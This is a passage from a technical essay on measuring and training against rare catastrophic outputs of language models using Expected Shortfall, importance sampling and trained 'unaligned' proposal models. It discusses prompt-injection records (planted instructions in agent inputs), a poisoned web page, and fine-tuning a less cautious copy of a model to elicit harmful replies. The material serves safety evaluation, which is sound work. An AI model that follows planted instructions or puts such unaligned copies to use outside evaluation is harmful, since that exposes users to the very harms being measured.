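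This is time inconsistency, which *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) names as one reason ES is hard to optimise over several steps. Tracking the tail level resolves it in this example. The adversary makes a failed call ten times as likely, which uses up all the reweighting it is allowed, so the tail level after a failure is 1. At that level ES is the plain average, and retrying has the lower average (6 against 10).

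### An error in the optimisation method

Dynamic programming solves a multi-step problem by working backwards, finding the best action in each late state before moving to earlier ones. Chow and colleagues applied it to pairs of a state and a remaining tail level, and concluded that it finds the policy with the lowest ES. Later papers adopted the method, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the method can miss the policy with the lowest ES, no matter how finely the tail levels are divided.

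Their counterexample uses rewards; here the loss is 100 minus the reward. A run starts in state A or state B with equal probability, and α = 0.5. In B the loss is always 90. In A the agent can play safe and lose 100, or gamble and lose 150 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. If the agent plays safe, the worst half of runs all start in A, so ES is 100. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of all runs that lose 150 and another 30% that lose 90, so ES is 114. The lowest possible ES is therefore 100.

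Dynamic programming gives 96, which no policy achieves. The adversary can set the probability of A to any value q, which is then also the remaining tail level in A. For each q, the program uses the better action in A at that level. This is the safe action for q below 0.6, with an average loss of 90 + 10q, and the gamble for q above 0.6, with an average loss of 150 − 90q. The adversary maximizes the average loss by choosing q = 0.6, which gives 96.

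The program lets the agent choose its action after seeing q. A real agent must commit to a way of acting in A before the adversary reweights anything. If the agent commits to playing safe, the adversary chooses q = 1 and gets 100. The program rules this out because at q = 1 the adversary has no budget left in A, and the gamble then has the lower average loss, 60 against 100. But an agent that plans to gamble faces a different worst case, with an ES of 114. So time inconsistency can remain even when the program tracks the tail level correctly.

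Hau and colleagues also give an example, on the same loss scale, in which the method calculates an ES of 0 for an action whose true ES is 100 and chooses it over an action with an ES of 50. They show that the gap can be arbitrarily large. Godbout and Durand prove that the method never overestimates a policy's ES, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is.

A policy trained with this method can still be useful. Chow and colleagues tested theirs on a simulated vehicle crossing a grid with 80 obstacles. They trained one policy for the average cost and one for ES at α = 0.11, then randomly shifted obstacles and ran each policy 400 times. The average-cost policy failed in more than 120 runs and the ES policy in 5. The ES policy's successful routes had about 4 percent higher cost. These results support training for ES, but they don't show that the policy had the lowest possible ES.

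### What remains valid

The recursive formula is correct for a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the adversary's choices, so an evaluator can use it to calculate the ES of a finished model. Hau and colleagues found that a similar published formula for the entropic value-at-risk, the worst case over a KL set, fails even for a fixed policy. They also proved that a decomposition by tail level works for optimising VaR.

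Optimising ES through the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is unaffected. At a fixed threshold t, the objective is the average of (L − t)₊, and ordinary dynamic programming works if the state includes the loss so far. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* does this by storing the threshold and updating it with the reward at each step. In the counterexample, t = 90 gives the correct values of 100 for playing safe and 114 for gambling.

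The Lagrangian method for training language models also uses this formula, so the error doesn't affect it. A model that reads the full transcript of a run can usually work out the loss so far. An agent that discards or summarises old text may lose that information and so be unable to follow the best policy.

The tail-level method was supposed to produce a single policy for every starting α. Godbout and Durand show that this is impossible in general if the policy sees only the state and the remaining tail level. In their example, runs that start at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a remaining level of 0.5, but the best action there is different for each. They recommend training a separate policy for each tail level of interest. Liu, Wu and colleagues' language model, which takes α as an input, avoids this particular conflict because it receives the starting α throughout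 and can act differently in the three cases.

### Nested Expected Shortfall

Nested ES avoids time inconsistency by applying ES at every step. The calculation starts at the last step, takes the ES of the loss there, adds it to the loss of the step before, and repeats. Each step can multiply probabilities by up to 1/α, so two steps at α = 0.1 can multiply them by up to 100. In the example with two risky steps, the nested reweighting makes both failures certain, although both steps fail in only one run in a hundred. Nested ES is therefore 2, compared with 1.1 for ES applied to the whole run. Chow and colleagues describe such measures as very conservative, since the worst can happen at every step.

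At α = 0.01, a nested adversary can raise the probability of any token from 0.01 or more to 1. Over a long output, it can therefore make a text of 500 such tokens certain, even if the text has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ under the model. A developer could limit the total amplification to a factor of 100 by using a level of 0.01^(1/500) ≈ 0.991 at each step, but then no token could become more than about 1 percent more likely, and a disaster that depends on one unlikely token would get little extra weight. The same problem occurs in the two-step example, where a level of √0.1 ≈ 0.32 at each step gives a nested ES of 0.63, well below the true ES of 1.1.

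Even with the same α at every step, nesting is not always more cautious. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) argues that repeating a risk measure can give a higher or lower result than applying it once. It gives a lower result in the earlier example, where the nested ES is 5 and the pooled ES is 6.25. The pooled adversary halves the probability of the prompts that rarely lead to a loss, which lets it multiply the probability of a bad output on those prompts by 200. A nested adversary can multiply a probability by at most 100 in one step.

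### Tokens, tools and users

In most work on MDPs, the adversary changes how the environment responds to an action. When a language model writes a reply, the environment is deterministic, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. The randomness comes from the prompt and the model's sampling, so the adversary reweights those. Godbout and Durand consider only policies that always choose the same action in the same situation, to separate the environment's randomness from the policy's. Under that restriction, a model would always give the same reply to a fixed prompt, so the adversary would have nothing to reweight.

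In an agent run, the adversary can also change the probabilities of tool results and user messages. All of these changes share one budget. Suppose a poisoned web page appears in one search in a thousand. At α = 0.01, the adversary could raise that to one in ten, but this would use the whole budget, so it could not also make the model more likely to obey the page.

Small changes can also exceed the cap if they persist over many steps. Suppose an update to the sampling software makes every token in some harmful 500-token reply 1 percent more likely. The whole reply becomes 1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145 times as likely, which is beyond the cap of 100. Fifty tool responses that each become 10 percent more likely have a similar effect, since 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117. An ES ceiling measured before such a change doesn't guarantee the same limit on the average loss afterwards, even though each step looks almost the same. As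 runs get longer, the ceiling covers only smaller changes per step.

### Risk-aware stepwise alignment

Zhang and colleagues use nested risk measures to train language models in Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment (RSA), a method published in December 2025. They chose nested measures because these can be optimised recursively, one token at a time. "Stepwise" refers to the two stages of training, one for helpfulness and one for safety. In both stages, the model learns directly from pairs of replies that people have compared.

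In the safety stage, training raises the probability of the safer reply relative to the other, starting from the helpful model π_r. The risk measure Φ enters through a term that tracks how far the new model π has moved from π_r along a reply y:

D(x, y) = Σ_t Φ( ln π_r(z | x, y_{<t}) − ln π(z | x, y_{<t}) )

Here z is a possible next token drawn from π_r, and y_{<t} is the reply before position t. If Φ were a plain average, each term would be the KL divergence between the two models at that position. For Φ, Zhang and colleagues use either CVaR, which averages only one tail of these differences, or an entropic risk measure, which weights them exponentially.

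The tail in this formula therefore consists of tokens whose probabilities have shifted a lot, and these tokens need not be harmful. A large shift can even make a model safer. The formula may help prevent erratic changes during training, but it does not bound the ES of harm. It also sums terms along replies in the dataset, so a catastrophic reply that is missing from the data has no direct influence.

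For one test, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and evaluated it on R-Judge, a set of records of agent interactions. The model has to decide whether each record is safe or unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe records that it identifies, specificity is the share of safe records that it accepts, and F1 combines recall with the share of its warnings that are correct. SACPO is an earlier two-stage method without a risk measure, and Ra-DPO applies a risk measure to a single objective. These are the results on records with injection attacks, in which someone plants instructions in the material that an agent reads:

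| Model | F1 | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.0% | 64.0% | 39.7% |
| Ra-DPO with CVaR | 60.3% | 72.5% | 36.5% |
| SACPO | 62.5% | 83.0% | 22.9% |
| RSA with entropic risk | 68.7% | 91.0% | 30.8% |
| RSA with CVaR | 68.8% | 81.0% | 49.1% |

Compared with SACPO, RSA with CVaR accepts more than twice as many safe records and misses slightly more unsafe ones. It still flags about half of the safe records as unsafe. Judging from the percentages, the test set has about 200 unsafe and 214 safe records. Calling every record unsafe would then give an F1 of 65.1%, which is less than 4 points below RSA's score and above SACPO's.

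R-Judge also measures whether a model recognises danger in someone else's transcript, which is a different skill from avoiding harmful output. To test the model's own replies, Zhang and colleagues used 83 prompts designed to provoke harm, with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. They report that RSA had higher harmlessness scores, with less spread, than the other methods, and conclude that it suppresses rare, severe harms. A test with 83 prompts can compare how models handle openly dangerous requests, but is far too small to measure harms that occur once in many thousands of replies.

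## What the estimate and the gradient miss when no catastrophe is sampled

A developer who sets a ceiling on ES has to estimate it from outputs sampled from the distribution P. If none of those outputs is catastrophic, the estimate is the same as it would be for a model that never produces a catastrophe, and the policy gradient does nothing directly to make catastrophes rarer. A smaller α doesn't help, because it only moves more weight onto the worst outputs in the sample.

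### Reweighting a finite sample

Suppose the developer draws n outputs with losses L_1, …, L_n and gives each a probability of 1/n. A tail reweighting of this sample is a set of weights q_1, …, q_n that add up to 1, with no weight above 1/(αn). Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define ES for a dataset in this way:

estimated ES = largest value of Σ q_i · L_i, where 0 ≤ q_i ≤ 1/(αn) and Σ q_i = 1

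An output outside the sample has no term in this sum, so its weight is zero at every α.

When αn is at most 1, the cap 1/(αn) is at least 1. The adversary can then put all the weight on the worst output, so the estimated ES is the largest loss in the sample. With 100,000 samples, every α of one in 100,000 or less gives the same estimate.

### Estimates for the running example

With n = 100,000 and α = 0.01, the tail holds 1,000 outputs. The sample contains about 2,000 ordinary bad replies, more than enough to fill it. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.1. If the sample contains k of them, then

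estimated ES = (1000 · k + 1 · (1000 − k)) / 1000 = 1 + 0.999k

In 90.5 percent of samples there are no catastrophes, and the estimate is 1.0. In another 9 percent there is exactly one, and the estimate is 2.0. The true ES is 1.0999, and no sample of this size gives an estimate close to it. If the developer required an ES of at most 1.05, they would wrongly accept the model about nine times in ten.

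| Samples n | Tail sample αn | Chance of no catastrophe | Estimate with one catastrophe | Chance of wrongly passing a limit of 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 99% | 10.99 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 2.00 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 37% | 1.10 | 37% |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.005% | 1.01 | 7% |

Even ten million samples sometimes give the wrong answer, because a set that contains ten catastrophes on average contains five or fewer about 7 percent of the time.

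The usual checks of precision don't reveal the error. In a sample of 100,000 without a catastrophe, all 1,000 tail losses equal 1, so their standard deviation is zero. The estimate is also 1.0 in each half of the sample and in every resample drawn with replacement (the bootstrap). It would still be 1.0 if a catastrophe had a loss of 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, although the true ES would then be about 101. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes the same problem for probabilities: the sample frequency of an event much rarer than 1/n is almost always 0, whether its probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

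For the same total number of outputs, sampling fewer prompts many times each makes a miss more likely. Suppose only one prompt in 10,000 can lead to a catastrophe, and one in 100 replies to such a prompt is catastrophic. A test with 100,000 different prompts and one output for each finds at least one catastrophe about 9.5 percent of the time. A test with 1,000 prompts and 100 outputs for each has the same expected number of catastrophes, but finds one only about 6 percent of the time, because it usually includes no dangerous prompt. Measuring the risk of a particular request still requires many outputs, since Angell and colleagues found requests that produced a harmful reply only after 10,000 or more samples.

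### Missed jumps and downward bias

At α = 0.01, the estimate is correct on average, since 1 + 0.999 · 0.1 = 1.0999. The estimate is slightly too low for most samples and much too high for a few.

At α = one in a million, the estimate is also wrong on average. Here αn is 0.1, so the estimate is the largest loss in the sample, which is 1000 if the sample contains a catastrophe and 1 if it doesn't. Its average over many samples is about 96, but the true ES is 1000.

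The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula explains the difference. At a fixed threshold t, the expression t + E[(L − t)₊]/α is an ordinary average, so its sample version is correct on average. But the estimated ES uses the t that gives the lowest value in each sample. The average of these minima can't be higher than the minimum of the average, and Levy and colleagues use this to prove that estimated ES is never too high on average. At α = 0.01, practically every sample of 100,000 has its minimum at t = 1, so the bias is negligible. At α = 10⁻⁶, a sample with one catastrophe has its minimum at t = 1000, which limits the estimate to 1000.

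If the developer fixed t at 1 instead, a sample with one catastrophe would give an estimate of 1 + 999/0.1 = 9,991, and the estimates would average to the correct 1000. But nine samples in ten would contain no catastrophe and still give 1, so removing the bias doesn't help a developer whose only sample is one of those nine.

### How quickly the error shrinks

For losses between 0 and M, Levy and colleagues prove that the bias is at most a constant times the smaller of M and M/√(αn). The 1/√(αn) rate can't be improved in general, because yes/no losses attain it. For example, a harm with a loss of 1 and probability exactly α has an ES of 1, but its estimated ES averages about 0.96 with an effective tail sample of 100 and 0.63 with an effective tail sample of 1. If losses vary smoothly around the threshold, the bias shrinks faster, at a rate of 1/n.

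Random error also shrinks at least as fast as M/√(αn). If at most a fraction α of losses exceed the threshold t, the variance of (L − t)₊/α is at most M²/α, and averaging over n samples divides it by n. For the running example at n = 100,000, this bound is 1000/√1000, or about 32, while the actual standard deviation is 0.32. The bound is much larger because it covers the case where catastrophes fill the whole tail, and here they make up only a ten-thousandth of it.

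For catastrophes with probability p, the expected number in the sample, np, is a better guide to precision than the effective tail sample, αn. The relative error in their contribution to ES is about 1/√(np), so measuring that contribution to within 10 percent takes about 100 catastrophes. In the running example, that means 100 million samples and an effective tail sample of a million. An effective tail sample of 1,000 is ample for ordinary harms but far too small to measure the contribution of catastrophes this precisely.

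Losses without an upper limit, such as money lost through an agent's mistakes, can be even harder to estimate. If very large losses are common enough, the variance is infinite, and the average of L^m is finite only for some lower power m between 1 and 2. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) gives error bounds for this case that shrink like n^(−(m−1)/m)/α. Halving the bound takes four times as many samples when m = 2, eight times as many when m = 1.5, and about 2,000 times as many when m = 1.1. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, find the same dependence on n, apart from logarithmic factors, when a learner uses the samples to choose a model. They also prove that no learning method can do better without stronger assumptions.

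Statisticians often stabilise such estimates by limiting the influence of extreme samples, which is risky when those samples are the ones that matter. Mulumudi and colleagues study an estimator that caps each loss at a level that rises with the sample size n. Their formula, applied with the second moment of the loss, gives a cap of about 320 for 100,000 samples of the running example. The capped loss has an ES of 1.03, so the model would pass a limit of 1.05 even if the developer knew P exactly. The cap reaches 1000 only at about a million samples, enough for the developer to expect one catastrophe.

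They also propose an estimator for data that an attacker may have corrupted. It divides the sample into blocks, caps the losses and takes the median of the block estimates. This limits the effect of rare extreme losses, including real catastrophes. If one block out of 20 contains a catastrophe, the median barely changes. With one corrupted sample in a million, their guarantee permits an error in the running example of about 0.1, up to a constant factor, and the catastrophes' entire contribution to ES is also about 0.1.

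### Choosing the model with the lowest estimate

Optimisation makes the problem worse, because it favours models whose bad outcomes are missing from the sample. Suppose model A is the running example, and model B never has a catastrophe but gives replies with a loss of 1.05 in 2 percent of cases. B is safer by true ES, 1.05 against 1.0999. With 100,000 samples from each, A has the lower estimated ES nine times in ten, and a single sampled catastrophe reverses the choice. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that some instability of this kind is unavoidable for losses with infinite variance. In their construction, one model is strictly better, yet the probability that changing one observation can reverse the choice falls only as a power of the sample size n.

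Choosing the lowest estimate from many candidates increases the chance of a misleading result. In the running example, an estimate from a million samples misses the catastrophes 37 percent of the time. If a developer tests 20 equally dangerous versions on a million separate samples each and keeps the one with the lowest estimate, that estimate misses them more than 99.9 percent of the time.

Researchers in finance have measured this effect for portfolios. Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015), in *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, assume independent Gaussian returns, for which they know the best portfolio. They then work out how much worse the true ES becomes when an investor minimises estimated ES instead. The table gives the number of observations needed per asset, with their confidence levels converted to tail levels:

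| Excess over the lowest possible ES | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.025 | α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 47 | 72 | 83 |
| 10% | 17 | 24 | 35 | 40 |
| 25% | 7 | 9 | 12 | 12 |

For 100 stocks at α = 0.025, getting within 5 percent takes 7,200 daily returns, or almost 29 years of data. Returns with fatter tails than the Gaussian need even more. With too few observations, the true ES of the chosen portfolio grows without limit while its estimated ES falls to zero, so the estimate is most misleading when it is lowest. *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* reports a similar finding by Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn that portfolios that trade estimated return against estimated ES are fragile even with ideal Gaussian data.

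Kondor (2014), in *Estimation Error of Expected Shortfall*, explains that in a short sample, one asset may by chance earn more than another every day. An investor who minimises estimated ES then buys as much as possible of the first and bets against the second, because this never loses money in the sample. Kondor calls the apparent free profit a mirage, because it can disappear in the next sample.

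The extreme version depends on unlimited bets against assets. Language models have no equivalent, because output probabilities can't be negative. The penalty for drifting from the reference model also limits how far training can follow a chance pattern in the sample. Kondor recommends penalties of this general kind, known as regularisation. They reduce overfitting, but a model that stays close to its reference also keeps roughly the reference model's rate of unseen catastrophes.

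### Training on small batches

If an output has a one-in-a-million probability of being catastrophic, about one training batch in 2,000 contains a catastrophe when each batch has 512 outputs. If that probability stays constant, 10,000 training steps produce about five catastrophes.

Suppose the trainer recalculates the threshold from each batch at α = 0.01. The tail holds about five outputs, and an average batch has ten ordinary bad replies. In about 94 percent of batches, the threshold is 1 and no loss exceeds it, so the constraint's gradient is zero. In about 6 percent, five or fewer ordinary bad replies appear, so the threshold drops to 0 and the update makes those replies less likely. The remaining 0.05 percent of batches contain a catastrophe.

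*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* calls a tail of identical outcomes a tail barrier and proves that larger batches can make the barrier harder to escape. If the worst 25 percent of outcomes are identical and α = 0.05, the chance of getting even one useful gradient in a million steps with batches of 400 is below one in ten million. In the running example, a batch of 5,000 would almost always have enough ordinary bad replies to keep the threshold from dropping to 0, but only one batch in 200 would contain a catastrophe.

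Lowering α to one in a million makes the problem worse. The threshold is then the largest loss in the batch, so no loss can exceed it and the gradient is zero even when the batch contains a catastrophe. The batch estimates of ES average only 1.5, while the true value is 1000. But small batches can work well when difficult cases are common. Levy and colleagues found that batches of ten examples caused negligible bias when they trained image classifiers.

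Keeping the threshold at 1 from batch to batch avoids the zero gradient when a catastrophe appears. The penalty on that output is 99,900λ, or about 195λ after averaging over the batch. This is about 2,000 times the average contribution of catastrophes per step, because most batches contain none. The gradient is correct on average but extremely noisy.

Gradient clipping, a common safeguard that shortens any update above a set length, can then remove most of the signal. Suppose λ = 1, the gradient of the catastrophe's log-probability has length 1, and the clipping limit is also 1. Clipping shortens the catastrophe's contribution from 195 to about 1 and doesn't enlarge the updates from other batches to compensate. Without clipping, a single output could dominate the update and damage unrelated behaviour, so turning it off isn't a solution.

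The multiplier λ can also leave a sampled catastrophe unpenalized. Suppose the ceiling is 1.05, the threshold is 1 and λ has fallen to 0 because every recent batch had an estimated ES of 1.0. When the first catastrophe appears, the policy update still uses λ = 0 and applies no penalty. After that update, λ rises by 195 times its step size. It then falls by 0.05 times its step size in each batch without a catastrophe, so it would take about 3,900 such batches to return to zero. The next catastrophe usually arrives sooner and is penalized. Updating λ before the policy would penalize the first one too.

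Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, try to learn from samples outside the tail. Because CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels up to α, they can add a VaR term without changing the objective, and they train that term on every sampled run. In their tests, this used the data much more efficiently than the standard CVaR gradient. However, a run that contains a catastrophe is always in the tail, so the runs that the standard gradient discards never contain one. Their method may still help an agent whose disasters combine several steps, if training has seen each dangerous step separately. It has much less relevant data when a language model has never produced anything like the catastrophic reply.

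### Why the signal fades

Successful training makes bad outputs rarer, so there are fewer chances to learn from them. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, note that standard reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model samples it. This is the motivation for RePULSe. In a small experiment, they found that standard methods did make fast progress at first and then very little.

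A simplified model gives the rate. Suppose a catastrophic reply has probability p and shares no parameters with other replies. Each time it appears in a batch, the update lowers ln p by a fixed amount s. A batch of N outputs contains it with probability about Np, so the average change per step is

change in ln p ≈ −N · s · p

which means that 1/p grows by about N · s per step. If training takes 10,000 steps to reduce p from one in a million to one in two million, then after 100,000 steps p is one in 11 million, and reaching one in a billion takes about 10 million steps. Each halving takes twice as long as the one before.

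The catastrophe's term in an exact gradient would also shrink as the catastrophe became rarer, because that term is proportional to the catastrophe's probability, p. This is partly reasonable, since a rarer catastrophe does less expected harm. But a developer who needs to reduce p to one in a billion can't expect to do it by training the same way a little longer.

Real models share parameters between replies, so training can reduce the probability of outputs it has never sampled. Zhao and colleagues mention that it can do this by lowering the probability of similar outputs or by raising the probability of good ones, since all the probabilities must add up to 1. A model that learns to refuse common dangerous requests may well refuse rarer ones too. The ES estimate can't measure this reduction, because it is 1.0 whether or not the unseen catastrophes have disappeared.

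### What remains of the reweighting view

The theorem still holds for the true ES, but the developer doesn't know whether the true ES is at most d. An estimated ES of at most d guarantees only that the average loss is at most d in every group of at least αn outputs from the sample. To extend that guarantee to P, the developer needs an upper confidence bound on the true ES that allows for what the sample missed.

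The constraint works as intended for common harms. If ordinary bad replies have a loss of 1 and probability 0.005, they contribute 0.5 to ES at α = 0.01. With 100,000 samples, the standard error of that contribution is about 0.02. A batch of 512 contains two or three such replies on average, which is enough for training to reduce them steadily.

Q* is also the distribution the developer ought to sample from. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* proves that drawing training runs from the tail, with the right correction, reduces the variance of the ES gradient to at most α times its usual value. In the running example at α = 0.01, one in 20 batches of 512 drawn from Q* would contain a catastrophe.

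Even Q* consists almost entirely of ordinary bad replies here, and those contribute nothing to the gradient at a threshold of 1. Sampling outputs in proportion to their probability times their excess loss, P · (L − t)₊, would be better. In the running example, this gives the model's own distribution restricted to catastrophes, which Angell and colleagues also identify as the ideal proposal distribution for estimating the probability of harm. Sampling from it directly requires already having a way to find catastrophes, but a proposal can try to approximate it.

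### Checks for a test or training log

A developer can detect most of these problems from the recorded losses. The developer should log both αn and the number of sampled outputs that the grader scored as catastrophic. If that number is zero, the estimate covers only ordinary harms, however large αn is.

Recalculating ES at smaller values of α is another useful check. In the running example, a sample without a catastrophe gives an estimate of 1.0 at every α from 0.01 down, while the true value rises from 1.1 to 1000. A flat curve means that either the sample contains nothing worse than the ordinary harms or the grader's scale can't record anything worse.

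The developer can also add one imaginary but plausible catastrophe to the data. With 100,000 samples, this raises the estimate from 1.0 to 2.0. If the limit is 1.05, the model now fails, which shows that it passed only because the sample contained no such output. The developer would need about two million samples for the estimate to stay within that limit after adding one catastrophe.

After choosing between several models, the developer should test the winner on fresh samples. If its estimated ES rises, a lucky first sample probably helped it win. An unchanged estimate is reassuring about common harms, but a second sample of 100,000 will usually miss the catastrophes too.

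The training log should record how often the constraint's gradient is exactly zero. Whenever a catastrophe appears, it should also record λ and the length of the gradient before and after clipping. It should include the number of catastrophes per million outputs throughout training. A fall from one to zero is weak evidence of progress, because a model whose catastrophe rate is still one in a million has a 37 percent chance of producing none in a million outputs.

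## Estimating the probability of outputs too rare to observe

The worst-case reweighting Q* is also the best distribution to sample from when estimating the probability of the tail. Suppose catastrophes have probability p, and set α = p. Q* is then the model's distribution restricted to catastrophes, and it makes each of them 1/p times as likely as the model does. The importance weight that corrects for this is p. Every sample from Q* would therefore give an estimate of exactly p, so one sample would be enough.

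The theorem doesn't provide a way to draw such samples, and calculating their weight requires already knowing p. Practical methods approximate Q* with a second model, steer the original model's sampling towards the tail, or extrapolate from milder cases.

### The cost of sampling from the wrong distribution

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, give a rule for how many samples from one distribution q are needed to estimate averages under another distribution Q:

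n ≈ e^KL(Q ‖ q)

The rule assumes that the logarithm of the density of Q with respect to q stays close to its average, which is the KL divergence. For Q* and samples from P, the density is 1/α everywhere in the tail, so the divergence is ln(1/α) and n is about 1/α. This matches the number of draws it takes, on average, to see one output from a tail with probability α. A one-in-a-million catastrophe would therefore take about a million samples to observe once.

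The rule also applies to a proposal, a second model that produces tail outputs more often. If one in ten of the proposal's outputs is catastrophic, and the different catastrophes keep their relative frequencies, the divergence is ln 10 and the number of samples needed falls from a million to about ten. But any mismatch in those relative frequencies adds to the divergence, and it accumulates over tokens. A mismatch of 0.05 per token adds 10 over a 200-token reply, which multiplies the number of samples needed by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The total is then about 220,000 samples, so the proposal loses most of its advantage over plain sampling.

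### Importance sampling for a probability and for ES

To estimate p, the evaluator draws n outputs from the proposal q, gives each an importance weight w = π(y | x) / q(y | x), and calculates

estimated p = (1/n) · Σ w_i · 1{output i is catastrophic}

This is correct on average if the proposal can produce every catastrophe that the model can. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split its error into two parts:

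(relative standard error)² = (1/n) · ( (1 − r)/r + χ²/r )

Here r is the share of the proposal's outputs that are catastrophic, and χ² measures how unequal the weights of those outputs are, calculated as their variance divided by the square of their average. In the running example, a proposal with r = 0.1 and equal weights gives each catastrophic output a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵. With 1,000 samples, the relative standard error is 9.5 percent. Plain sampling would need about 111 million samples to match that. If χ² is 10 instead of 0, the error rises to 33 percent.

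The same weights work for ES through the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula:

estimated ES = min over t of ( t + (1/(αn)) · Σ w_i · (L_i − t)₊ )

At a fixed t, this estimates an ordinary average. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the best proposal for any average, which draws each output in proportion to its probability times the absolute value of the quantity being averaged. For ES, the proposal is again proportional to P · (L − t)₊, so it draws only catastrophes in the running example.

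Minimising over t with samples from that proposal would go badly wrong, however. The proposal never produces an ordinary bad reply, so the estimated loss distribution contains only catastrophes with a total probability of one in a million. Over non-negative t, the minimum is at t = 0, and the estimated ES is 0.1 instead of 1.0999. The solution is to combine two samples. Ordinary samples from the model find the threshold, t = 1, and measure the excess loss from ordinary harms, which is zero here. The proposal measures only the catastrophes' share:

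estimated ES = 1 + 999 · (estimated p) / 0.01

With the 1,000 proposal samples above, the result is 1.10 with a standard error of about 0.01.

When catastrophes depend mainly on the prompt, the evaluator can apply the same idea by changing which prompts are tested and leaving the model as it is. Suppose a classifier flags one prompt in a thousand, and the flagged prompts include every dangerous one. Testing only flagged prompts raises the catastrophe rate from one in a million to one in a thousand, so each output is given a weight of 0.001 to correct the estimate. A test of 100,000 outputs then contains about 100 catastrophes instead of 0.1. If the classifier misses half of the dangerous prompts, the estimate is half the true value, and the evaluator cannot detect the error from the sample.

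### Proposals made from the model itself

Angell and colleagues built their proposals from less cautious versions of the model under test. In their results, repeated sampling raised the share of harmful requests with at least one harmful reply from 1.6 to 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.0 to 27 percent for Phi-4, and from 0.3 to 18 percent for Olmo-3-7B. Llama-3.1-8B looks safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but Qwen2.5-7B looks safer after about 1,000.

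A less cautious model produces more harmful replies, but if it differs too much from the original, the importance weights become very unequal. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the proposal close to the original and choose its settings by minimising an estimate of KL(Q* ‖ q), the quantity in Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule. They tune the settings on a tenth of the requests and use the same proposal for every request.

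The estimates matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 plain samples would contain a harmful reply only about 5 percent of the time. The advantage was greater for rarer behaviour. In a separate test on leading but harmless questions, it was larger for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) than for made-up facts, which were more common.

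The comparison can't confirm probabilities far below one in 10,000, because its reference values come from 10,000 plain samples per request. It also leaves out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful reply. Even with ten harmful replies in 10,000, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. For one request, the method estimates Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply at 5 × 10⁻¹², which is far too small to check by plain sampling in practice.

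The choice of wording may also matter more than a precise estimate for any one wording. When Angell and colleagues had the requests reworded, the probability of harm often changed by orders of magnitude, even though the rewording wasn't meant to defeat the safeguards. An evaluator who wants to estimate the risk of a topic has to average over many wordings, which is practical only if each estimate takes little compute.

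### Training a proposal for events nobody has seen

Building and tuning a proposal this way requires some examples of the harmful behaviour. Yang and colleagues developed iterative unalignment for events so rare that no examples are available. The method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, using a smooth score that rises before the event occurs. A penalty limits how far the copy drifts from the original, and the algorithm strengthens this penalty when the importance weights become too unequal. The trained copy then serves as the proposal.

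The score doesn't have to match the event exactly. If the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the score could reward deletion commands alone. It would then also favour harmless deletion attempts made without the permissions, which waste samples but count as zero in the estimate. A score that omits some of the ways the event can happen is more dangerous, because the proposal may then rarely sample them.

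The main tests estimate the probability that a given token appears somewhere in a short text. These estimates are easy to check even for one-in-a-billion events, because adding up the model's next-token probabilities for that token along ordinary samples gives a precise reference value. For GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation used for training. With only 128 samples per estimate after training, 95 percent of estimates for events between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true value. This is rough, but evaluators often need only the order of magnitude for events this rare.

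The gains were much smaller for events involving several words. The table shows three cases in which three given words must appear in order in a ten-token text. The sample counts are those needed to bring 95 percent of estimates within a factor of ten.

| Probability of the event | Plain samples | Proposal samples | Efficiency gain, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
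| 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

Training the proposal uses tens of thousands of samples, so it saves samples only when plain sampling would need far more. When the words could appear in any order, the largest gain was 11-fold, because the proposal had to cover every ordering. Three words have only six orderings, and harmful replies can take many more forms than that. The 800-fold figure is therefore good evidence that a trained proposal can reach one-in-a-billion events, but weak evidence of how many samples it would save on real harms. The tests also used texts of at most 50 tokens and models of at most 2.6 billion parameters.

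### Splitting

Splitting avoids the need for a proposal by turning one rare event into several more common ones. If a run has to pass through levels 1 to K to reach the event, then

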